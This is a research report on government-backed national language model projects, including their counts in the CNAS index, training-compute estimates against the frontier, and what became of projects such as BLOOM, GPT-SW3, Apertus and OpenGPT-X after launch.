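# What happened to publicly backed national language model projects after their launch

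## What a publicly backed national language model is

A publicly backed national language model is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that a government has helped to pay for, house or staff for a national or regional purpose. Usually the purpose is to have a system that works well in the country's own languages, or one that a foreign company cannot withdraw. Since 2020 dozens of governments, including those of China, France, Sweden, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, have backed such projects. Many of the launches drew a good deal of publicity, but what happened afterwards drew much less. Some teams kept training new models, while others turned to a foreign company's model, closed, or became part of a larger firm. These outcomes matter for forecasts of how many organisations will be able to train AI systems close to the world's best, and for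 laws based on the assumption that only a few companies can.

### How a language model is made

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from what came before. Its predictions depend on its parameters, a long list of numbers that start out random. In pretraining, the first and usually the most expensive stage, the developer runs trillions of words through the model. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the words that actually came next more likely predictions. Developers count the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

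Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters, called active parameters, process any given token. DeepSeek V3, from a Chinese company, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments.

The usual measure of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations in it, or FLOP. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, about two to make the prediction and about four to work out the correction. Apertus, a model from Switzerland's public research universities, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The larger of the first two models from SEA-LION, Singapore's programme for Southeast Asian languages, had 7 billion parameters and 980 billion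 tokens, according to *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024). That comes to about 4 × 10²² FLOP, or about 1/150 as much. Both figures cover only the final run. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate that failed runs and experiments bring the total to between 1.2 and 4 times as much.

Adaptation covers whatever a developer does to the parameters after pretraining. It can mean continued pretraining on more raw text, in Khmer or Burmese for instance. It can also mean fine-tuning on questions paired with good answers, or reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's answers and adjusts the parameters towards higher scores. An organisation can do all of this to a model that somebody else pretrained, called its base model, and so use far less computing. Pretraining Apertus took about 6 million chip-hours (hours of work by individual AI chips), according to figures that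 Lu and colleagues collected. A later SEA-LION model from Singapore, which also has 70 billion parameters but uses Meta's Llama as its base, took about 76,000. Meta had already used something like 6.4 million chip-hours to pretrain a Llama model of that size.

In the last step, release, a developer can keep the parameters private and sell access over the internet, or publish them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper, defines open-weight models as systems whose parameters are free for anyone to download and adapt. The developer of an open-weight model may still keep the training data secret.

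A project trains from scratch when it does its own pretraining without starting from another organisation's parameters, even if it relies on foreign suppliers. SEA-LION's first version, for example, met this definition while using American chips in Amazon's cloud. An organisation that decides on and carries out its own pretraining from scratch is an independent developer, however small the model.

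A near-frontier model is one whose training took at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run at the time, so the cutoff rises as the largest run grows. Measuring by test scores or by months of lag behind the leading models can give a different answer. A training-compute threshold is a fixed number of FLOP above which a legal or voluntary rule applies to a model. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set one at 10²⁵ FLOP. By the calculation above, Apertus falls a little short of it.

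### What a government can supply

The most obvious contribution is money, and the sums vary widely. Chavez reports about $52 million for SEA-LION, $7.4 million for TAIDE (Taiwan's effort to build a chatbot free of mainland Chinese influence), and only about $560,000 in disclosed government funds for Sweden's GPT-SW3. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Brazil has set aside $200 million for a national model, and that projects commonly combine state, corporate and private money.

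A project with a small public grant can also receive a large public contribution in kind, such as computing time. BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, was trained on Jean Zay, a supercomputer owned by the French state, under an allocation from the national computing agency. In its acknowledgements, the project's paper, *BLOOM* (2022), also credits French and Dutch public research funds with supporting several contributors. Hugging Face, an American company, provided storage and some of the computing. French public spending on the model would therefore not appear in any single budget line.

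Governments also hold data. Taiwan's team adapted Llama with government and media texts, and Sweden's team drew on Litteraturbanken, a free digital collection of the country's literature. States can buy shares, too. The French and German governments supported the 2023 financing rounds of two start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and the Canadian government led one for Cohere. They can also sign contracts, as France and Germany did in November 2025 with Mistral and the German software company SAP for AI systems in public administration.

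Lu and colleagues, some of whom worked on Apertus or SEA-LION, describe three arrangements for building a national model: a ministry builds it in-house, a publicly funded institute or university builds it, or a company builds it under enough government influence to put national aims first. They put more weight on control over how the model develops than on the builder's legal form. Buying access to a finished commercial system, as the US Department of Defense does when it contracts with OpenAI, does not create a national model.

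### How many there are

The fullest count comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the web page of its Sovereign AI Index, defines a sovereign AI project as a government-backed initiative with an explicit tie to national strategic interests and material public investment in computing, models or data. Under the rules in CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), a project needs both a document, such as a law, a grant agreement or a procurement contract, and a real contribution. Speeches and press-release partnerships do not qualify. Where the budget is public, a model project needs at least $250,000 of government money. CNAS set this minimum low so that it would not mistake a poor country's small budget for a lack of ambition.

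As of June 2026 the index held 184 projects in 67 countries and the European Union. Most are data centres, supercomputers and schemes for sharing computing time. Models make up 32 percent, which works out to 59 projects, though a note on the same page gives the number as approximately 63. Pablo Chavez, who co-wrote the index, reported in Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* that 43 of the 50 model projects listed in January 2026 had published their parameters or promised to.

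It is harder to say how many train from scratch, because CNAS gives two inconsistent figures. Its index page counts 21 such projects out of 63, or a third. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), an August CNAS commentary on the same data, puts the share at about 40 percent of all model projects but gives no denominator. The best clue to the source of that figure is Chavez's January breakdown. Of the 50 projects then on the list, 40 had disclosed their method: 17 trained from scratch, 19 adapted a base model, and 4 did both. Several fractions calculated from these numbers are close to 40 percent.

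| What the fraction counts | Date | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, among all model projects | June 2026 | 21 of about 63 | 33% |
| The same, plus the 4 that did both in January | June 2026 | 25 of about 63 | 40% |
| From scratch only, among projects with a known method | January 2026 | 17 of 40 | 43% |
| From scratch or both, among all model projects | January 2026 | 21 of 50 | 42% |

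At least a third of the 63 model projects in CNAS's June data train from scratch. The true share could be higher, since for 17 or more of them neither a base model nor training from scratch is on record. CNAS puts the share at 40 percent, and 25 of 63 fits the June data best. This assumes that CNAS's count of 21 leaves out projects that both train from scratch and build on a base model, and that there are still four of those. If the 21 included them, the number would not have changed since January, but CNAS says it has roughly doubled every year. The 25-of-63 reading also has a flaw, because CNAS calls 40 percent a new high and the January share on the same basis was 42 percent. The index may have combined an old total with a new count.

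Two of the index's rules limit its use for tracking projects over time. CNAS leaves out the United States and China, and includes only projects that began or became active on or after 1 December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. It also classifies projects as announced, in procurement, in development or operational. CNAS updates the index when a project is cancelled, but it has no label for projects that have ended or that gave up their own pretraining and adopted someone else's model.

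### Why governments pay for them

CNAS names security, economic growth, culture and autonomy as motives, and notes that they overlap. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, adds soft power, which it treats as Singapore's main reason. Chavez found that the motive governments state most often for the models themselves is language. Language is also a practical concern. In 2023 Taiwan's national academy released a trial model that, when asked about National Day, gave the date of China's, 1 October. The developers blamed unforeseen uses and the model's tendency to make things up, but training data from China probably contributed.

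The desire for autonomy has grown recently. In 2026 the US government blocked access to Fable, a model from the American company Anthropic. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, people abroad worried mainly that Washington held a "kill switch" over other countries' AI, and less about what the model could do.

A national model can also begin as a test of new hardware. Lu and colleagues recount that the Swiss decided to build Apertus when their new public supercomputer, Alps, came into service with about 11,000 AI chips, because they wanted to find out whether it could handle work on that scale. A project that begins this way may have no plan for a successor.

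### Five things that can happen after the launch

A project has *continued from scratch* if the same team or its direct successor has pretrained another model of its own. It has *switched to a foreign base model* if its newer models start from parameters that an organisation abroad trained and released. Such a project is still active and may serve its users better than before, but there is one fewer independent developer.

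A project has *stopped training* when its organisation survives, perhaps selling software or advice, but no longer trains language models. It has been *absorbed by a larger organisation* when another company or institution has taken over its team or programme, whether or not training continues. It has *ended* when its funding or consortium has run out and nobody has carried on the work. This includes both planned finishes and cancellations, because they have the same effect on the number of developers.

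One project can pass through several of these. SEA-LION pretrained its first models from scratch in 2023 and built the next generation on Llama a year later. A firm can stop training and then find a buyer. Counting only each project's latest position would hide, for example, that a team now adapting foreign models once pretrained its own.

### Twelve projects to follow

Counting outcomes requires a cohort, meaning all the projects that started in a given period, whatever happened to them later. Suppose ten projects start and six close. Someone who then surveys only the active projects will find four and may conclude that national models last. Lists of available models have this problem, and so, to a degree, does an index that doesn't mark which projects have ended.

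The cohort in this report consists of twelve projects. Each started between 2020 and 2023, had a national or regional aim, and received substantial public support in the form of money, computing time, staff or contracts. A project's start year is the year its programme publicly began, or the year of its first model if no public programme came before it.

| Project | Country | Year | Public backing |
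|---|---|---|---|
| Wu Dao | China | 2021 | Institute financed by the Beijing government |
| BLOOM | France | 2021 | Time on the state's Jean Zay supercomputer |
| Luminous (Aleph Alpha) | Germany | 2022 | Public contracts and political support |
| GPT-SW3 | Sweden | 2022 | Government grant |
| OpenGPT-X | Germany | 2022 | Federal grant to a research consortium |
| Falcon | United Arab Emirates | 2023 | Abu Dhabi's state research institute |
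| Jais | United Arab Emirates | 2023 | State-founded university, with the company G42 |
| SEA-LION | Singapore | 2023 | National programme |
| TAIDE | Taiwan | 2023 | Government project |
| LLM-jp | Japan | 2023 | National research institute |
| Poro/Viking | Finland | 2023 | University staff and time on the LUMI supercomputer |
| ALLaM | Saudi Arabia | 2023 | State data and AI authority |

The CNAS index excludes Wu Dao, which was Chinese and began before the index's cutoff. BLOOM, Luminous, GPT-SW3 and OpenGPT-X also began before the cutoff. Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI* dates Wu Dao's first version to early 2021 and its second, with 1.75 trillion parameters, to June of that year. The Star's *Beijing-funded AI researchers surpass Google and OpenAI with new language processing model* (2021) called the second version the most sophisticated language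 model in the world. The city of Beijing put 340 million yuan, about $53 million, into the institute behind Wu Dao in 2018 and 2019, according to VentureBeat's *China's massive multimodal model highlights AI research gap*.

Some of the twelve projects are borderline cases. Aleph Alpha was a private firm with private investors, but it qualifies because it had public contracts and the German government openly wanted a national champion. BLOOM was trained on a French supercomputer, but its team was international, an American company helped to organise it, and it aimed to serve many languages rather than one country. TAIDE never pretrained a model from scratch, so its history is evidence about the survival of public programmes but not about the loss of independent developers. Mistral, whose first financing the French government supported, has almost as good a claim to inclusion as Aleph Alpha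 but is not among the twelve. Because Mistral has prospered, leaving it out makes the outcomes look somewhat worse than they would in a wider cohort.

The sample is only twelve projects, all well known enough for someone to have written about them. It leaves out any that collapsed before releasing a model, which makes the group look more successful than it would with them included. The twelve are also older than most of the field. CNAS logged 51 new projects of all kinds in the second half of 2025 and another 41 in the first half of 2026, and the governments behind them have been able to see how the early ones fared.

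## How far the models are from the frontier

The rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter for each token lets outsiders estimate the compute of any project that publishes those two numbers:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying the list of numbers that represents a token by large tables of parameters. Each parameter is used in one multiplication, and the product is added to a running total, so making a prediction takes two operations per parameter for each token. Learning from the prediction takes four more. The training algorithm works backwards from the error, layer by layer, and does two more rounds of multiplying and adding at each layer, each the same size as the original. One round calculates how much each of the layer's inputs contributed to the error, which the algorithm needs before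 it can move to the layer below. The other calculates which way to adjust each parameter. Training therefore takes six operations per parameter for each token.

The formula slightly undercounts the operations because it leaves out part of attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in the same text. These comparisons use arithmetic but no parameters. *Apertus*, the Swiss model's technical report (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), gives a total of 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, counted with a short script, while the formula gives 6.3 × 10²⁴. The comparisons account for nearly all of the 7 percent difference.

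### Four estimates

BLOOM took three and a half months to train. Its 176 billion parameters and the usual figure of 366 billion training tokens give 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (2024), a study of the smaller BLOOM models, puts their training text at about 341 billion tokens. Using that figure for BLOOM would give 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

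Falcon-180B, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, took about ten times as much compute to train. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports 180 billion parameters and more than 3.5 trillion training tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developers called this the largest openly documented pretraining run and ranked the model among the three best in the world, with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2-Large. Apertus, released two years later, used less than twice as much compute.

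The fourth case is A.X K1, which the mobile operator SK Telecom trained from scratch for the South Korean government's sovereign AI programme. According to the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), the model has 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active, and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. The formula gives 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The three pretraining stages SK Telecom describes total 9.26 trillion tokens, which would give 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

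SK Telecom also published details of its hardware, which allow a second estimate that does not depend on the token count. The company planned to run 1,024 of Nvidia's H200 chips for about 75 days, at 384 trillion operations a second each, for a total of 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In the first configuration, each chip ran at only 95 trillion operations a second, partly because the model's experts were spread across many chips and the cloud network between them was a bottleneck. Regrouping the experts raised the rate to 261 trillion, and other changes brought it to 302 trillion. To make up the shortfall, the company added 512 chips after several days, and pretraining took about 73 days.

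If the extra chips arrived after a week, the run used about 2.6 million chip-hours. A total of 2.0 × 10²⁴ operations would then average 211 trillion a second per chip. An H200 can do at most about 990 trillion a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the implied utilisation is 21 percent. SK Telecom did some of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, where the peak is twice as high and utilisation would be nearer 11 percent. If every chip had sustained the best measured rate throughout, the total would have been 2.8 × 10²⁴, so the formula is unlikely to be wrong by more than about half.

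The Apertus team estimates that repeating the run, including overheads, would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips with almost the same peak speed. That also works out to 21 percent.

### The largest run at the time

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps databases of AI models, estimates the compute used in the largest training runs. When a developer publishes enough information, Epoch calculates compute from the parameters and training tokens, or from the number of chips and the length of the run. Otherwise it estimates compute from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tested it on models whose compute it knew. Epoch puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on hardware and training time. It puts Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶. Google's PaLM, the largest known model when BLOOM came out, had 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training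 tokens, according to *Multilingual Large Language Models and Curse of Multilinguality* (2024). Those numbers imply 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Model | Release | Training FLOP | Largest known run at release | Times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 3.9 × 10²³ | PaLM, 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 7 |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6 |
| Apertus-70B | September 2025 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ | 74 |
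| A.X K1 | January 2026 | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ | 250 |

The gap in training compute was less than tenfold in 2022 and 2023 and had grown to roughly a hundredfold by late 2025. BLOOM used 15 percent of the compute of the largest known run and Falcon-180B used 18 percent, so both were near-frontier models by a cutoff of one-tenth. Apertus used 1.3 percent and A.X K1 used 0.4 percent. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses the same cutoff for models near the largest run.

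Errors in Epoch's estimates could not explain this change by themselves. Even if GPT-4 took 2.2 times as much compute as Epoch estimates, and Grok 4 took 2.2 times less, the gap would still have grown from a factor of 12 for Falcon-180B to a factor of 34 for Apertus.

The early gaps to the largest known models looked small partly because the leading companies had not yet shown their newest ones. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, a month after BLOOM's release, and kept it private until the following March. Measured against GPT-4, BLOOM was already more than 50 times behind. Falcon-180B was 13 times behind Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced three months later.

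Some developers with state links stayed close to the frontier for longer. Epoch puts Mistral Large 2, from the French company Mistral, at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, when the largest known run was Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5 × 10²⁵. Its list also includes a model from Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, at about 1.1 × 10²⁵. Both companies could pay for training with their own or investors' money. The table, which shows a widening gap, covers public institutes, universities and one subsidised company working with a fixed allotment of chips.

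The public projects' chip allotments hardly grew. The Falcon team used up to 4,096 chips in 2023, and the Apertus team used up to 4,096 newer ones in 2025. Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centre grew from the equivalent of 80,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in August 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025, and that the record has doubled about every seven months. The compute used in the largest known training run grew 24-fold between GPT-4 and Grok 4, while the compute used by the public projects grew 1.8-fold between Falcon-180B and Apertus.

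Grok 4 was still the largest known run in Epoch's 2026 summary, but the frontier has almost certainly moved since. Epoch finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Extending that trend from Grok 4's release in July 2025 gives about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. An estimate based on hardware is lower. The largest data centre known to Epoch, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle in Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100 chips. Using all of it to train one model for three months, at 300 trillion operations a second per chip, the best rate SK Telecom reached, would take about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is 240 times the compute of Apertus and 800 times that of A.X K1.

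SK Telecom's next Korean model, A.X K2, has probably not closed much of this distance. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (August 2026) describes a model with 688 billion parameters in total but the same 33 billion active parameters as A.X K1. The extra experts give it more room to store knowledge without adding to the arithmetic per token, so it could use more pretraining compute than A.X K1 only by training on more text. Because frontier compute grows fivefold a year, A.X K2 would have needed about 25 trillion tokens to avoid falling further behind.

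### What the compute figure misses

Apertus took more than three times as much compute as A.X K1 but is much weaker. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers, Apertus got 30.6 percent right, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. A.X K1 got 74.0 percent on GPQA Diamond, a harder selection from the same set. The two teams ran the test differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

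Better methods get more capability from the same amount of compute. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked improvements that rival laboratories had found. Those laboratories find improvements by running many experiments, and the compute reported for a final training run does not include them.

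Developers behind the frontier can copy many of the leaders' research results. SK Telecom took A.X K1's attention design from the Chinese company DeepSeek and chose the size of the model's experts from published research on how such models scale. In theory, followers should therefore use less of their computing for experiments and more for the final training run. Epoch AI checked this against the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax's spending fitted the theory and Z.ai's did not. With only three companies to compare, Epoch called the evidence inconclusive.

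Followers can also use other models to make their training text. Models rewrote or extracted trillions of the tokens in A.X K1's pretraining data. SK Telecom used one of its own small models to rephrase Korean web pages and another to extract text from scanned and formatted documents. It used a mix of open models and its own earlier ones to turn difficult scientific texts into step-by-step reasoning. It also prompted "teacher" models with lists of technical topics to draw out knowledge that was scarce in ordinary web text. Others paid for the compute used to train the open teachers, and the formula does not count it.

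The Apertus team also used other models, though only after pretraining. It trained Apertus on answers from stronger models, which it ranked with a scoring model built on Meta's Llama. For politically sensitive questions, the team wrote a charter of eleven principles based on Swiss constitutional values and surveyed Swiss residents, who overwhelmingly agreed with the principles. Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored Apertus's answers against this charter.

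Post-training can change a model's scores a great deal while using a small part of the compute. SK Telecom fine-tuned one copy of A.X K1 on 2.9 million examples of direct answers and another on 4.6 million examples of long reasoning. It then averaged the two copies' parameters, giving the reasoning copy 80 percent of the weight, and trained the result further so that users could switch between the two styles. Apertus had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and its team gives this as one explanation for its weak mathematics and coding. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without that training.

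### The gap in months

A compute ratio can also be expressed as a delay. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, a model trained with 1/74 of the compute of the largest run is 32 months behind. By this measure, Apertus was nearly three years behind when it was released, and A.X K1 was almost three and a half years behind.

A.X K1's delay is shorter when measured by test scores. SK Telecom compared it with two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1 from August 2025 and GLM-4.6 from September. With reasoning switched on, A.X K1 came first on 7 of 23 tests, tied for first on another, and came last on 9. It did best in mathematics and on some of the Korean tests. On a Korean knowledge exam, it scored 80.2 percent, against 76.5 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 79.9 for GLM-4.6. It was far behind on questions about long documents, scoring 36.0 against their 53.3 and 54.3. Overall it was roughly level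 with, or a little behind, open-weight models that were three to five months old.

Those Chinese models were some months behind the best closed ones. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI (2026) noted that Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek R1 were closing in on American models released only months before. R1 appeared in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models. Adding the two delays puts A.X K1 somewhere between half a year and a year behind the frontier. This estimate is rough because the margin of error for a single model on Epoch's index can be 5 points, or about four months of progress at 14 points a year.

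The delay in test scores was therefore much shorter than the delay in compute, but it may understate how far behind the project was. SK Telecom chose the tests and ran them itself, and its two comparison models were not the strongest in the world. Doing well on public exams is also the easiest skill to train. When A.X K1 had to answer directly, without reasoning first, it scored below both Chinese models on eight of nine tests. Direct answers probably depend more on what a model learned in pretraining, the stage that the shortage of compute would affect. SK Telecom attributes the remaining gap mainly to the scale of its pretraining. A project that catches up by learning from published models also depends on how good those models are and whether their developers keep publishing them.

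### What Apertus can do

Apertus did not get the same benefit from its compute. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering school and professional subjects, the finished 70-billion-parameter model scored 69.6 percent. Llama-3.3-70B, an American model of the same size from December 2024, scored 87.5 percent. Even Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which is more than a year older than Apertus and has about a ninth of the parameters, scored 72.4 percent. The gap between Apertus and Llama-3.3-70B was larger in mathematics, where they solved 30.8 percent and 60.3 percent of a set of competition problems.

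The Apertus team prefers to compare its model with other fully open models, whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the parameters. Apertus does better in this comparison, though it doesn't lead on every test. OLMo-2-32B, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, has less than half as many parameters but scored higher on MMLU, with 77.9. Apertus scored higher on INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge in 44 languages, with 58.2 against OLMo's 52.9. Llama-3.3-70B, whose training data is secret, scored 71.9 on INCLUDE.

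Apertus also scored lower than the American model, 67.2 to 74.3, on the Swiss team's own test of knowledge about Switzerland, which has questions in the four national languages and English. The team had collected court decisions, parliamentary proceedings and Swiss web pages, but left them out of pretraining to keep the process as neutral as possible.

The national model has a clear advantage in language. Romansh, one of Switzerland's four official languages, has six written varieties. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested translation between German and all six using BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one. From Rumantsch Grischun, the standard form, into German, Apertus scored 44.7 and Llama-3.3-70B scored 35.6. Translating into Romansh is harder. From German into Sutsilvan, a regional variety, Apertus scored only 8.2 and Llama 6.6.

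Some of the weakness comes from the team's deliberate choices. About 40 percent of the pretraining text is in languages other than English, and the full set covers 1,811 languages. The team also removed text from websites that had opted out of AI crawling, including copies made before the owner opted out. This cut the main English collection only from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion tokens, but the lost pages may have been better than average. The team also trained the model in a way that makes it much less likely to repeat its sources word for word.

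Early reviews of Apertus were in line with its test scores. Winkler, in *Apertus tested*, a review for the German technology site heise, concluded that the model could not catch up with the leaders. Herzog (2025) reported in *Apertus* that the model had been criticised for its mistakes and that experts thought it needed time. Apertus 1.5 followed in July 2026 with better reasoning and instruction following, according to *Apertus 1.5*, an announcement by EPFL, one of the two universities that lead the project. The national supercomputing centre, CSCS (2026), published the same announcement, in which Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

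Such a model can be good enough for translation, as in the southern Swiss canton of Ticino. The canton's employees translate large numbers of documents between Italian, German, French, Spanish, Romanian and Ukrainian. Many of the documents are confidential, so the canton wanted a closed system of its own. Its computer centre has installed a translation tool that runs on Apertus, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*. The canton uses a fine-tuned version, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* site, which announced the project in March 2026. The Basel news outlet Bajour runs Apertus on local machines to prepare local political news for its newsletter, and EPFL researchers have used it as one of the starting points for medical models.

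Translation suits Apertus better than most tasks because it needs wide language coverage and little mathematics or long reasoning, and a clerk can check the result. The canton could have kept its documents just as confidential by running Llama or Qwen on its own machines, and both score higher on most tests. Unlike them, Apertus has a public record of what went into its training data and a team in Switzerland that can change how the next version is trained.

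## Research consortia and state laboratories

Few public projects have a permanent team like the one that maintains Apertus. More often, universities, research institutes and sometimes companies form a consortium for a single project. They apply to a ministry or the European Union for a fixed-term grant, often for two or three years, and to a public supercomputing centre for chip-hours on a machine shared with physicists and climate scientists. They hire researchers on contracts that last as long as the grant. The researchers collect and clean text, train a few small models to catch mistakes with little compute, use much of the allocation on one large run, and publish the result. When the money runs out, the people who understand the training code find other jobs, and training a second model requires new applications.

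A state laboratory gets a new budget every year. It keeps its researchers between models and owns or rents chips, so it can prepare the next model while the last one is still training. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi, which develops Falcon, works this way. Several projects combine features of consortia and state laboratories. For example, some have permanent professors who must apply for computing time.

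### BLOOM

BigScience, the group that built BLOOM, was an unusually loose consortium. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), in *BigScience*, trace it to conversations in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and officials from the two public bodies behind Jean Zay, a supercomputer with nearly 2,700 AI chips. They settled on a model of about 100 billion parameters. After receiving a grant of computing time, the project opened to outsiders. More than 1,200 people registered, and the organisers could trace a direct contribution from 365 of them.

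BigScience never became a legal entity. Founding one would have taken too long, and an informal project allowed engineers at companies to join without formal approval from their managers. But BigScience could not hire staff, pay its contributors or buy licences for text. Most participants were volunteers who fitted the work around their jobs. Hugging Face often supplied the people needed to meet deadlines. Two of its employees also managed the programme, one of them full-time. Akiki and colleagues think it far from certain that the project would have succeeded without this help.

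Ideally, a team agrees on rules for handling data, then chooses sources, then cleans them. BigScience also had to do much of this work at the same time, because the text had to be ready when the supercomputer became available.

The BigScience group held its last workshop on 27 May 2022 and released BLOOM in July. It never trained a successor. The computing grant had served its purpose, and the group had no employer to keep it together. Only 24 people answered a closing survey, and almost 70 percent of them said they would join a follow-up project.

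Several of the participants went on to build other models. *BLOOM* lists 35 major contributors. Three of them, Teven Le Scao, Lucile Saulnier and Thomas Wang, worked on Mistral's first model in 2023, and two others, Daniel Hesslow and Julien Launay, worked on Falcon. Pierre Colombo, who worked on BLOOM's data, later helped supervise the French contribution to a European model, according to CentraleSupélec's *Release of EuroLLM-22B, a large, fully open-source language model, trained in Europe*.

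Researchers at the University of Turku in Finland started from BLOOM's parameters and continued pretraining on Finnish text. BigCode, a follow-up project on programming languages, produced the StarCoder models and published a large collection of source code. An EU-funded consortium trained a model partly on StarCoder data and released it in December 2026, according to OpenEuroLLM's announcement, *Prelude 9B*.

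Private companies now use Jean Zay as well. In November 2026 the French cloud company OVHcloud unveiled its first language model, which it says it trained from scratch. Three public supercomputers, including Jean Zay, provided computing time worth €7 million, according to Telecompaper's *OVHcloud moves up AI value chain with launch of first in-house LLM*.

### GPT-SW3

Sweden's project had a more permanent home at AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, which developed GPT-SW3 with RISE, a state research institute. But it lacked a supply of chips. Ekgren, Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues (2023) complain in *GPT-SW3* that national supercomputers may have few AI chips and allocate time in amounts that do not suit large language models, while commercial clouds can be prohibitively expensive.

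The team first assembled the Nordic Pile, 1.2 terabytes of text in Swedish, Norwegian, Danish, Icelandic, English and several programming languages. It then used 160 chips to train six models, starting with the smallest, at 126 million parameters, and ending with one of 40 billion. Starting small helped the team find a software error. The first models kept switching subject in the middle of a text because the software had failed to mark where one document ended and the next began.

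Ekgren and colleagues estimate that the project used about 560,000 chip-hours, though they call this figure rough and probably too high. At the speeds they measured, the largest model needed about 200,000 chip-hours, and the five smaller ones together needed about the same. That leaves roughly a quarter of the total for failed starts, interruptions and tests. A team training a second model can avoid some of this extra computing because it already knows what goes wrong.

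After GPT-SW3, AI Sweden switched to a foreign base model instead of pretraining another model from scratch. It built its next Swedish model, Llama SW3, by continuing the pretraining of Meta's Llama on text from the Nordic Pile, which it had collected for GPT-SW3.

By 2026 a Swiss public model, Apertus, handled Swedish better than Sweden's own GPT-SW3 of similar size. *Reading the News* (2026), a study of adapting models to Swedish journalism, compared the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-SW3 with two slightly larger models, the small version of Apertus and Llama SW3, a Swedish model built on Llama. On a test of whether Swedish reviews are positive or negative, scored so that guessing earns about 0 and perfect answers 100, GPT-SW3 got 10, Llama SW3 got 80 and Apertus got 79. On a broad knowledge exam with four choices per question, GPT-SW3 was right 24 percent of the time, no better than chance,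 and Llama SW3 was right 37 percent of the time. When the models had to tell grammatical Swedish sentences from ungrammatical ones, both Swedish models scored about 9 and Apertus scored 34. The comparison leaves out the largest GPT-SW3, which would presumably have done better.

AI Sweden has since returned to pretraining as one of many partners in OpenEuroLLM, the consortium behind Prelude. AI Sweden's *OpenEuroLLM takes the next step for European AI sovereignty* (2026) describes the consortium's first year.

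### OpenGPT-X and SOOFI

In Germany, some of the same researchers have worked in two successive consortia. OpenGPT-X, led by the Fraunhofer research institutes, ran from January 2022 to March 2025 with about €14 million from the federal economics ministry. In November 2024 it released Teuken-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on text in all 24 official EU languages.

The successor, SOOFI (Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models), launched in November 2025, more than seven months after OpenGPT-X ended. The same ministry provided €20 million, this time only until the end of July 2026, according to *Rückenwind für die KI-Entwicklung in Deutschland und Europa* (2025), the launch announcement from KI Bundesverband, the German AI association that coordinates the project. Six research institutions and two start-ups joined. Nicolas Flores-Herr, who leads the language model team at one of the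 Fraunhofer institutes, said the new project would let his team continue its research and keep talented people in Germany, according to heise's *Soofi*. Among those who stayed were Mehdi Ali, Michael Fromm and Max Lübbering, who had worked on Teuken and co-wrote the new model's technical report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Röhr and colleagues, 2026).

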